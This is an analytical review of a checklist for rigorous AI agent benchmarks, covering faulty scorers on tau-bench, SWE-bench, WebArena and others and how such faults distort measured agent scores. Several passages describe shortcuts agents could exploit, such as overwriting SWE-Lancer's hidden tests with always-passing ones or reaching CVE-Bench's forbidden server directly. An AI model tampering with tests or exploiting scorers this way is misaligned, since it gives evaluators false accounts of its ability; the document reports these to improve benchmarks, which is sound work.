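The 20 items on outcome validity depend on how a benchmark grades its tasks, so developers apply only the relevant ones.

The simplest scorers match text. If the reference answer is "63 minutes", a scorer that compares whole strings should also accept "one hour and three minutes" (O.a.1) and ignore harmless extra words (O.a.2). Substring matching looks for the reference anywhere in the reply, so it tolerates extra words but creates other problems. "The ticket is not refundable" contains "refundable", so the scorer has to handle negation (O.b.1). It should also reject replies that list every possible answer (O.b.2), and the answer should be hard to guess (O.b.3). τ-bench meets none of these last three requirements.

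A language model used as a judge can recognise more ways of giving the right answer, but it also makes mistakes. One WebArena task asks how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, which adds up to 53, and the judge accepted this. Developers should therefore publish evidence of the judge's accuracy, consistency and agreement with people (O.c.1), though the checklist sets no minimum accuracy. They should also design the judge to resist manipulation (O.c.2).

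The usual way to check a program is a unit test, which runs one part of the code on chosen inputs. Developers should have people check the tests (O.d.1) and should measure the tests' quality, for example by how much of the code they run (O.d.2). Zhu and colleagues give an example from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts, in which the fault concerned missing values in the x and y coordinates. An agent's patch deleted missing values from x and y separately and stopped with an error if the two lists no longer had the same length. The patch passed because the test removed both values from the same rows, but it would fail whenever a row lacked only one of them.

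Fuzz tests compare the agent's program with a reference program on many automatically generated inputs. The inputs should include unusual cases (O.e.1) and cover different types, sizes and arrangements of data (O.e.2). They must also affect the output (O.e.3). For example, relu(x − 2) returns 0 whenever x is below 2. If every random input lies between 0 and 1, the correct output is always 0, and a broken program could pass the test.

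End-to-end tests go through everything a user would do. They should run all the relevant code (O.f.1) and give the same result each time (O.f.2). SWE-Lancer's tests have fixed time limits, so correct work could fail on a slow machine.

Other benchmarks check what the agent changed, such as a booking or a file. The scorer should accept every final state that counts as success (O.g.1) and check for unwanted changes elsewhere (O.g.2). The required change should also be too complex to make by accident (O.g.3). OSWorld and WebArena do not meet O.g.2 because their scorers inspect only the part of the environment relevant to the task, so an agent could update the right record, delete another and still pass.

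Benchmarks of multistep reasoning often grade an agent by comparing its final answer with a correct one. Developers should specify the required answer format (O.h.1) and make it hard to guess the answer (O.h.2). When no single answer is correct, they may use a measure of quality, which should be hard to raise without doing the task (O.i.1). For example, MLE-bench gives agents machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle and grades them by where their entries would have ranked against human contestants.

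### Reporting the faults that remain

Zhu and colleagues accept that developers can't remove every fault, especially with model judges and software tests. The 13 reporting items therefore concern what developers tell their readers:

- R.1 to R.6 require open tasks and evaluation software, protection against contamination, plans for updates, and a clear account of what the benchmark measures. Developers should also say whether they are testing a model or a whole agent.
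- R.7 to R.9 require an account of what the developers did about faults and how much the remaining ones could matter, in words and in numbers.
- R.10 to R.13 require measures of uncertainty such as confidence intervals, advice on interpreting imperfect scores, results from a non-AI baseline such as human experts, and results from a trivial agent.

Nine of the ten benchmarks reported no measure of statistical uncertainty, and nine had no plan to update their tasks. MLE-bench was the exception in both cases.

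To show how developers could meet R.9, Zhu and colleagues wrote a sample report for BIRD. A check of about 500 tasks had found that 11.65% of the reference queries were wrong. If e is this error rate and p₀ is a system's measured success rate, they estimate its true success rate as

$$\mu = e + (1 - 2e)\,p_0$$

For the leading system, which scored 74.9%, this gives 69.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 66.8% to 71.4%. They calculate that the system could rank anywhere from first to thirteenth.

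The correction appears to run in the wrong direction. If a share e of the references is wrong and a wrong reference always reverses the verdict, a system with a true success rate of p has a measured rate of e + (1 − 2e)p. A measured rate of 74.9% then implies a true rate of about 82%, not 69%. This assumes that a wrong answer always passes when the reference is wrong, which is unlikely because both would have to be wrong in the same way. If wrong references only cause false failures, the true rate is 0.749/(1 − 0.1165), or about 85%. Developers should still estimate the effect of known faults, but to do so they need to know whether the faults cause false passes or false failures, as well as the error rate.

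### Ten benchmarks assessed

Zhu and colleagues chose ten open benchmarks from the 17, favouring popular ones and covering every kind of capability. The score for each part is the percentage of applicable items the benchmark met. The table comes from the project's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* by Zhu, Jin and colleagues, where the overall score is the unweighted average of the three parts.

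| Benchmark | What the agent does | Outcome validity | Task validity | Reporting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Enters machine-learning competitions | 100 | 90 | 92.3 | 94.1 |
| Cybench | Solves cybersecurity challenges | 100 | 100 | 69.2 | 89.7 |
| GAIA | Answers questions as a general assistant | 100 | 60 | 53.8 | 71.3 |
| τ-bench | Serves simulated customers | 50 | 100 | 46.2 | 65.4 |
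| OSWorld | Operates a desktop computer | 66.7 | 80 | 46.2 | 64.3 |
| SWE-Lancer | Does freelance programming jobs | 50 | 80 | 53.8 | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs faults in software | 50 | 100 | 30.8 | 60.3 |
| BIRD | Writes database queries | 50 | 60 | 46.2 | 52.1 |
| WebArena | Uses websites | 50 | 40 | 46.2 | 45.4 |
| KernelBench | Writes programs for graphics chips | 0 | 80 | 53.8 | 44.6 |

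Of the ten benchmarks, seven have faults in task validity, seven have faults in outcome validity, and all have gaps in reporting. A benchmark is counted if it misses even one checklist item, so some of the faults are less serious than the totals suggest. MLE-bench, for example, is counted under task validity only because its prompt doesn't specify the versions of tools such as Python.

The size of each error is more informative. For SWE-bench Verified, an earlier study strengthened the tests and found that agents had passed about 5% of the tasks without repairing the fault. This inflated scores by only about 2%, but leading systems often have similar scores, so many rankings changed. Zhu and colleagues report in both their paper's introduction and their conference slides that 24% of the top 50 positions changed. An appendix gives 40.9% for SWE-bench Verified and 24.4% for SWE-bench Lite,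 another subset of SWE-bench, but probably swaps the two figures.

KernelBench had a much larger error, overstating the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues found this by asking a language model to look for flaws in a sample of agent-written programs and write tests for them. They checked the tests by hand, then ran them on all the programs from an earlier study. The summary of a talk by one of the researchers, Kang (2025), *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, gives a different result, that 31% of the programs graded correct were wrong. If 80% of the programs had passed, 49% would be correct under the first version and about 55% under the second.

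WebArena's string matching and model judge overstated performance by 1.4% to 5.2%. OSWorld's Chrome section understated one leading agent's success rate by 28 percentage points. Broken tasks made up 28% of that section (13 of 46), so the figure holds only if the agent did all 13 correctly.

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack vulnerable web applications. The revision reduced the benchmark's overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

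### How much the scores can bear

The checklist percentages are a poor guide to which benchmark to trust because every item counts the same, whether it concerns access to the grading files or a plan for future updates. SWE-Lancer scores 61.3%, slightly above SWE-bench Verified at 60.3%, even though an agent could get full marks on SWE-Lancer without doing any work. Weak tests raised scores on SWE-bench Verified by about 2%.

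An item's weight also varies by benchmark. Only two outcome validity items apply to SWE-bench Verified, so missing one lowers its outcome validity score by 50 points. Ten apply to WebArena, so each is worth 10 points.

The yes-or-no marks hide some doubtful judgements. SWE-bench Verified gets the point for checked tests (O.d.1), although, according to the note beside it, the paper mentions no verification process. KernelBench gets three reporting points for efforts that the assessors call "not sufficient". Cybench meets T.1 because agents can look up the tool versions themselves, which is presumably also possible in MLE-bench. WebArena fails the item on the judge's accuracy (O.c.1) in the main text but passes it in the appendix. A scale with a middle grade, or marks from two independent assessors, would have shown such cases.

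Many marks depend on what developers chose to write down. τ-bench loses points because its documentation doesn't specify how the scorer handles negation or lists of answers. This is reasonable for a checklist that rewards openness, but missing documentation is weaker evidence of a fault than an experiment that demonstrates one. A benchmark can also earn points it doesn't deserve because nobody has found its faults. Cybench gets three reporting points because the assessors found no faults that needed discussion, and most of the benchmarks pass T.10 because nobody had found a vulnerability. The experiments Zhu and colleagues ran to confirm and measure the problems they highlight are much stronger evidence than the checklist totals.

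The sample is also limited to 17 benchmarks and ends in March 2025. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the checklist may not be exhaustive, that more capable agents may raise new problems, and that later versions of the benchmarks may get different marks.

### Later use of the checklist

By late 2026, several teams had applied the checklist to their own benchmarks. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment-banking work, reports that it satisfies every relevant item. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) goes through the checklist's three parts in order and names the lack of a human baseline as its main gap. These self-assessments are useful when they list evidence and failures, but no independent reviewer has checked them.

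The most detailed example comes from Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026), in *MultiVerse*, a benchmark in which agents handle requests across simulated versions of services such as Gmail and Slack. They marked their own benchmark and five similar ones on all 43 items:

| Benchmark | Items met | Applicable items |
|---|---|---|
| MultiVerse | 28 | 33 |
| GAIA2 | 26 | 33 |
| AppWorld | 21 | 33 |
| AutomationBench | 19 | 31 |
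| HANDBOOK.md | 16 | 31 |
| Toolathlon | 14 | 31 |

The developers' own benchmark ranked first, so the ranking should be treated with some caution. But they list its five failures, three of them in text matching, and they inspected released code and records of attempts as well as published descriptions. They counted a text-matching item as missed if they found actual false passes or false failures, and all six benchmarks missed both O.a.1 and O.a.2. Zhu and colleagues had credited τ-bench and WebArena with these items based on the benchmarks' design, so marks from the two assessments are not comparable.

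Yang and colleagues also give a good example of evidence about a model judge. Human reviewers checked 200 attempts, and the judges' majority verdicts agreed with theirs in 92% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of check. Using the reviewers' verdicts would have changed the overall result of eight attempts and lowered the success rate from 44% to 42%.

The items seem to have changed little. The version on the lab's website and the one that Yang and colleagues label "v5" both have 43 items on the same subjects, though the numbering differs.

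### Faults after a careful release

Checks before release were not enough for Terminal-Bench, one of the six benchmarks in the study by Kim and colleagues. Before the developers released version 2.0, its tasks went through human review, review by language models and attempts to cheat the tests. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) still found that 28 of the 89 tasks needed repair.

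They started from the checklist but replaced its broad questions with three labels that indicate how to repair a task. In 57% of the faulty tasks, the instructions and the tests disagreed. For instance, one test required a database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, but the instructions didn't mention this. In 43%, something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a website, had changed since its release. In 29%, the environment had too little memory, time or other resources. Some tasks had more than one fault.

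The repairs changed individual agents' scores by up to 12 percentage points and moved some agents by up to three places in the ranking, but the overall order of the 19 agents stayed much the same. Most of the improvement came from five tasks whose tests had been rejecting valid solutions. The two weakest agents lost accuracy. A benchmark can therefore underrate strong agents more than weak ones, and a pass mark on the checklist would not show this.

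Buchanan and colleagues used AI agents for much of the audit. Two of the stronger agents largely agreed on what was wrong with each task (κ = 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). But people still had to decide which tasks needed fixing, because the audit workflow flagged only 71% of the tasks that the maintainers eventually repaired, and 43% of its flags were on tasks they left unchanged.

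Other researchers have built automatic auditors with their own categories. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes one that grades each fault by severity, which the checklist cannot do because its items carry equal points. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes another, which prompts the auditing model to report faults in the benchmark, not mistakes by the agent.

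*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) argues that developers should repeat an audit whenever they change the task, the scorer or the software that runs the agent. It examines the AutoLab benchmark, in which 24 tasks had shortcuts to a better score, but several agents completed such tasks without using the shortcuts. Such results are weak evidence that a benchmark meets T.10, because a later agent might use the shortcuts.

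### Whether the faulty benchmarks were repaired

The checklist's developers supplied some fixes themselves. By mid-2025, their code repository, UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, contained patches for τ-bench and OSWorld and a proposed fix for SWE-Lancer. Some of the developers had also built UTBoost, which generates additional tests for SWE-bench. These fixes affect published scores only if the people who run the benchmarks adopt them.

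OSWorld's developers released a revised version in July 2025, described in XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). A successor, OSWorld 2.0, has tasks that would typically take a skilled person more than an hour, according to Snorkel AI, a partner in the project. The software company ServiceNow released an audited version of WebArena called WebArena Verified, which Buchanan and colleagues cite as an example of checking and filtering existing tasks.

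New benchmarks still have similar faults. *Veritas* (2026), which presents a system for generating scorers, tested the official scorers of six newer benchmarks by running deliberately altered solutions through them. In DeepSWE, a software benchmark, 36 of the 106 tasks examined gave full marks to the reference repair with one piece missing. The model judge in MCP-Atlas changed its verdict on identical input in 72 of 500 tasks. In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, 57 of 146 tasks had scoring checks that were too weak. The rates were lowest for Terminal-Bench 4.0, where 6 of 66 tasks accepted a defective output, and for a related science benchmark, where 3 of 70 did. The tests differed between benchmarks, so these low rates are only weak evidence that continuous maintenance works.

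### What the 43 items leave out

The checklist has no item on time limits, although they can decide which agent looks better. More than half of the failed attempts on the repaired Terminal-Bench ran out of time. Buchanan and colleagues compared two scaffolds running the same model, GPT-5.4, and found a gap of about 20 percentage points. Most of that gap disappeared when they allowed up to 32 times as much time.

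Simulated users are also missing, even though τ-bench depends on them. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work that found that the simulated customer made errors in 40% to 47% of conversations in two parts of that benchmark. A capable agent could fail because the customer gave it the wrong information.

The checklist also doesn't require developers to show that interaction beats a single answer. The closest items are R.12, on non-AI baselines, and R.13, on trivial agents. A human expert baseline shows that people can do the tasks, but the experts normally interact with the environment as the agent does. A trivial agent shows how much of the score requires no skill, but the best single answer may require a lot of skill. A carefully built set of school mathematics problems with an optional calculator could satisfy every applicable item and still have a relative advantage of zero.

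The definition of task validity could cover this if designers named interaction as the capability they want to test. A task that a single answer solves would then be invalid, because an agent could succeed without that capability. R.5 requires designers to explain how their results relate to the capability they are testing, but they can do so without running a single-shot system.

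## How scoring faults distort the measured advantage

The relative advantage compares two benchmark scores, so it is only as reliable as the scorer. A fault cancels out if it changes both scores in the same proportion, but most faults change them unequally and make a task look more or less agentic than it is. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, an agent that did nothing scored higher than a working one.

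### Beaten by an agent that does nothing

In τ-bench's airline section, some customers ask for things the airline's rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A competent agent looks up the booking, checks the rules and refuses. The scorer then compares the final database with the expected one and, on some tasks, searches the agent's replies for required text. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, so the agent passes if the task has no required text. But an agent that ends the conversation immediately also passes such a task, because it leaves the database unchanged too.

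Zhu and colleagues found that this do-nothing agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 35% on the airline tasks. These are results from 2024 and 2025 on the original version of the benchmark. The do-nothing agent never receives an observation, so it counts as a single-shot function, and the measured relative advantage is

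$$\frac{0.35 - 0.38}{0.35} \approx -0.09$$

The negative value shows only that the GPT-4o agent fell well short of the best interactive policy, which could also score 38% by doing nothing. Even a perfect agent would have a measured advantage of at most 0.62 on these tasks.

Agents that attempt the tasks can score below 38% because they make changes they shouldn't, which an agent that does nothing cannot do. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that on the airline tasks, each additional deviation in an action that changes the environment cuts the odds of success by up to 92%. At that rate, one deviation would reduce a 50% chance of success to about 7%.

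Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard, which covers the same 50 tasks, has 26 entries, 13 of which score below 38%. The project's paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), identifies the entries that used its general-purpose scaffold. The table compares some of the results with the do-nothing score.

| Model | Scaffold | Score | Relative advantage over doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
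| o4-mini, high reasoning | Made for τ-bench | 56% | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 | Made for τ-bench | 48% | 0.21 |
| GPT-5 | General-purpose | 30% | −0.27 |
| o4-mini, high reasoning | General-purpose | 18% | −1.11 |
| DeepSeek R1 | General-purpose | 10% | −2.80 |

DeepSeek R1 passed five tasks, while an agent that does nothing passes 19. DeepSeek R1 must have failed at least 14 tasks that required no action, either because it changed the database or because the run broke down. Each entry is a single run, so small differences between scores mean little.

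If the scorer required a refusal in words, a system that told every customer "I'm sorry, that isn't possible" would still pass whenever the rules forbade the request. To prevent this, the scorer could require the correct reason, which usually depends on the booking, or check that the agent looked up the booking first. Removing the forbidden requests would reduce the do-nothing score to zero, but the benchmark would no longer test whether agents refuse when they should.

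Zhu and colleagues also describe an agent that outputs all the data in the database. It passes 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, partly because a few tasks require only a piece of text that appears somewhere in the data. Most of its airline score comes from leaving the database unchanged, and outputting the data adds only one task. Only a system with tools can read the database and copy it, but some required texts are as short as "4", which a single reply without tools could include by listing numbers.

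### What later versions changed

The 38% figure may not apply to current versions of the benchmark. In March 2026, Sierra, the company that develops τ-bench, released τ³-Bench with revised airline, retail and telecom tasks. The revisions correct wrong expected actions, clear up ambiguities and tighten the scoring. Sierra credits many of them to an audit by Amazon. The announcement doesn't include a do-nothing score for the revised tasks. The original tasks are still available, although their code repository now carries a warning that they "are not updated", according to a guide by the software vendor Future AGI.

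The successor benchmark, τ²-bench, still includes many forbidden requests, which the agent should refuse. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a November study, uses τ²-bench partly for this reason. On these tasks, a scorer that checks only the outcome can disagree with one that checks what the agent did.

The Princeton group instead removed faulty tasks. According to *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems in their grading or instructions, which leaves 26 in a cleaned version. A do-nothing agent passes 19 of the original 50 tasks (38%). Its score on the cleaned version could be anywhere from zero, if the group removed all 19, to 73% (19 of 26), if it removed none. Developers should therefore run the do-nothing agent again after every revision.

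### When the scorer accepts wrong results

Suppose a system truly solves a share s of the tasks, and the scorer accepts a wrong result with probability f. The system passes all the tasks it solves and a share f of the rest, so

$$\text{measured score} = s + (1 - s) \times f$$

If the true scores are 0.6 for the agent and 0.1 for the single answer, the relative advantage is 0.83. If f is 0.38, the measured scores are 0.752 and 0.442, and the relative advantage falls to 0.41. With a threshold of 0.5, the task would count as agentic on the true scores but not on the measured ones.

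The fault distorts the measured advantage more on hard benchmarks, because wrong answers accepted as correct make up more of the agent's score. The true relative advantage is the same in both rows of this table.

| True scores, agent and single answer | f = 0 | f = 0.05 | f = 0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| 0.06 and 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.07 |

The calculation assumes that the scorer is equally likely to accept a wrong result from any system on any task. τ-bench violates this assumption because its scorer always accepts silence on 19 airline tasks and never on the other 31, while it normally rejects a wrongly changed booking on any task. For the GPT-4o agent, solving the formula for s with f = 0.38 gives (0.35 − 0.38)/(1 − 0.38), or about −0.05. A success rate can't be negative, so the agent's own f must be below 0.38. Unequal values of f can reverse the sign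 of a real advantage, while a single f below 1 can only shrink it. Evaluators should therefore estimate f separately for each system, for example by checking a sample of its passes by hand.

In the extreme case, the scorer accepts almost anything that looks right. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own ComtradeBench in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. In this benchmark, agents collect trade records page by page from an unreliable data service. The scorer checked the format of a submission and the agent's report on its own work, but never compared the records with the real ones. On one task, they submitted the 2,345 correct records and then 2,345 invented ones, and both scored 0.987. An empty submission with a tidy report scored 0.648.

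A model can invent records without contacting the data service, so it could have done this in a single reply. Under the original scorer, fetching the real data has a relative advantage of 0 over inventing it. When Zhang and colleagues compared the submissions with the real records, the correct one scored 1 and the invented one 0, which gives a relative advantage of 1.

### When the scorer rejects correct results

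False failures can leave the relative advantage unchanged. If the scorer wrongly rejects 20% of correct results from both systems, true scores of 0.6 and 0.1 become 0.48 and 0.08. The absolute gain falls from 0.50 to 0.40, but the relative advantage is still 0.83 because both scores shrink by the same proportion.

On τ-bench, though, such errors mainly affect agents that attempt the tasks. *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists the kinds of fault the Princeton group removed, including answer keys with the wrong passenger details. An agent that enters the right details fails such a task, while the do-nothing agent still scores 38% overall. This makes the measured advantage over doing nothing too low.

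The scores are consistent with this explanation. Many agents score between 30% and 60% on the full set of 50 tasks in *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, original)*, while several score above 70% in *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The faulty tasks may also have been harder, so false failures may not explain the whole difference.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a way to look for false failures. The researchers gave two language models the transcript, airline policy and answer key for each failed run, and asked whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. This check covers only runs that the scorer rejected, so it can't find false passes and would have missed every task that the do-nothing agent passed.

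### Shortcuts that only an agent can take

A shortcut inflates the measured advantage of interaction if only the agent can use it. SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected ZIP file, but Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could replace them, without the password, with tests that always pass. A single-shot system that returns only a patch can't access the file.

Suppose both systems truly solve 30% of the jobs, so interaction adds nothing. If the agent passes half of the jobs it can't solve by tampering with the tests, its score rises to 0.65 and the measured relative advantage is 0.54. If it does this on all of them, the measured advantage is 0.70, and the task looks strongly agentic.

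The size of the bias depends on what the single-shot system is allowed to submit. If it can submit a list of commands and the ZIP file is always in the same place, it can overwrite the tests too. Both systems then score 100%, and the measured advantage is zero. A single reply could also exploit KernelBench's fault, because the submitted program could itself read the reference results from memory.

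Some shortcuts are less obvious than overwriting the tests. In CVE-Bench, agents could succeed by tricking a web application into contacting a forbidden server. But they could also reach that server directly over the same network, and the scorer counted this as a successful attack. Zhu and colleagues report that blocking the direct route lowered success rates by 10%.

The scaffold may also give the agent information that the single-shot system lacks. In December 2025, the Princeton group removed one τ-bench agent from its leaderboard because its scaffold included examples from the test set. Comparing that agent with an ordinary single reply would have counted the benefit of the leaked examples as an advantage of interaction.

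### What a trivial agent can detect

Running a trivial agent is an easy way to find some of these faults, and under item R.13 of the checklist, developers should publish the result. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks and found no published result for nine of them. For the tenth, GAIA, they accepted the results of a search engine. This was generous, because a search engine is quite good at finding information. It is closer to a simple fixed pipeline, which is a more demanding baseline than an agent that does nothing.

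If a trivial agent without observations passes some tasks, its score limits the measured advantage, as any single-shot score does. A score of zero is much less informative. On BIRD, a database benchmark, a do-nothing agent scores 0%, which shows only that the scorer rejects empty answers. Zhu and colleagues cite this score in their sample report as confirmation that the evaluation is rigorous, but many of BIRD's reference queries are wrong. A do-nothing agent also can't reveal whether weak software tests accept plausible but faulty patches, whether the scorer rejects correct work, or whether a skilled agent could tamper with the tests.

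Other simple agents can reveal other faults. On ComtradeBench, a fixed script with no language model scored 96.8 out of 100, while agents running on Claude and Kimi each scored 97.5. The script interacts with the data service, so its score doesn't measure how well a single answer would do. But the small gap shows that the models contributed almost nothing, because the scaffold already retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Zhang and colleagues then left these decisions to the models and based the score on the records themselves. The eight models they tested scored from 0 to 0.974.

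A random agent is useful where a task offers a fixed set of actions. Chen and colleagues flagged any environment in System1-Arena where random choices succeeded in at least 20% of episodes, or where models generally succeeded at least 90% of the time. They made these environments harder by removing help or allowing fewer decisions. In some maze and puzzle games, for example, they limited the agent to twice the length of the shortest solution. They then ran a scripted policy to confirm that each adjusted task was still solvable.

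A high step limit can reduce the measured advantage of interaction. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025), an agent that moved at random for up to 1,000 steps per attempt reached the goal with an average probability of 0.399 across 43 planning tasks. Because the agent ignored what it saw, it was in effect following a random fixed plan, and the best fixed plan for each task must do at least as well as the average random one. If an attempt ends automatically at the goal, the relative advantage of interaction over a fixed plan is at most about 0.6 on these tasks, even though they look interactive.

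An agent that acts at random can score differently from one that does nothing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that random actions change very little in the game Minecraft but could do serious damage in other environments. On τ-bench, an agent that called tools at random might change bookings and fail tasks it would have passed by doing nothing. A filter based only on random actions could therefore miss the 38% that a do-nothing agent scores.

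Scripted solvers test for the opposite fault, where the scorer or environment makes correct work fail. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a set of environments for testing scientific discovery, runs a scripted solver and a naive policy on every instance that the models attempt. If the solver fails, the task or the scorer is probably faulty, and if the naive policy passes, the instance may need no skill. Adding a single reply from a capable model on the same instances would provide the missing estimate of B.
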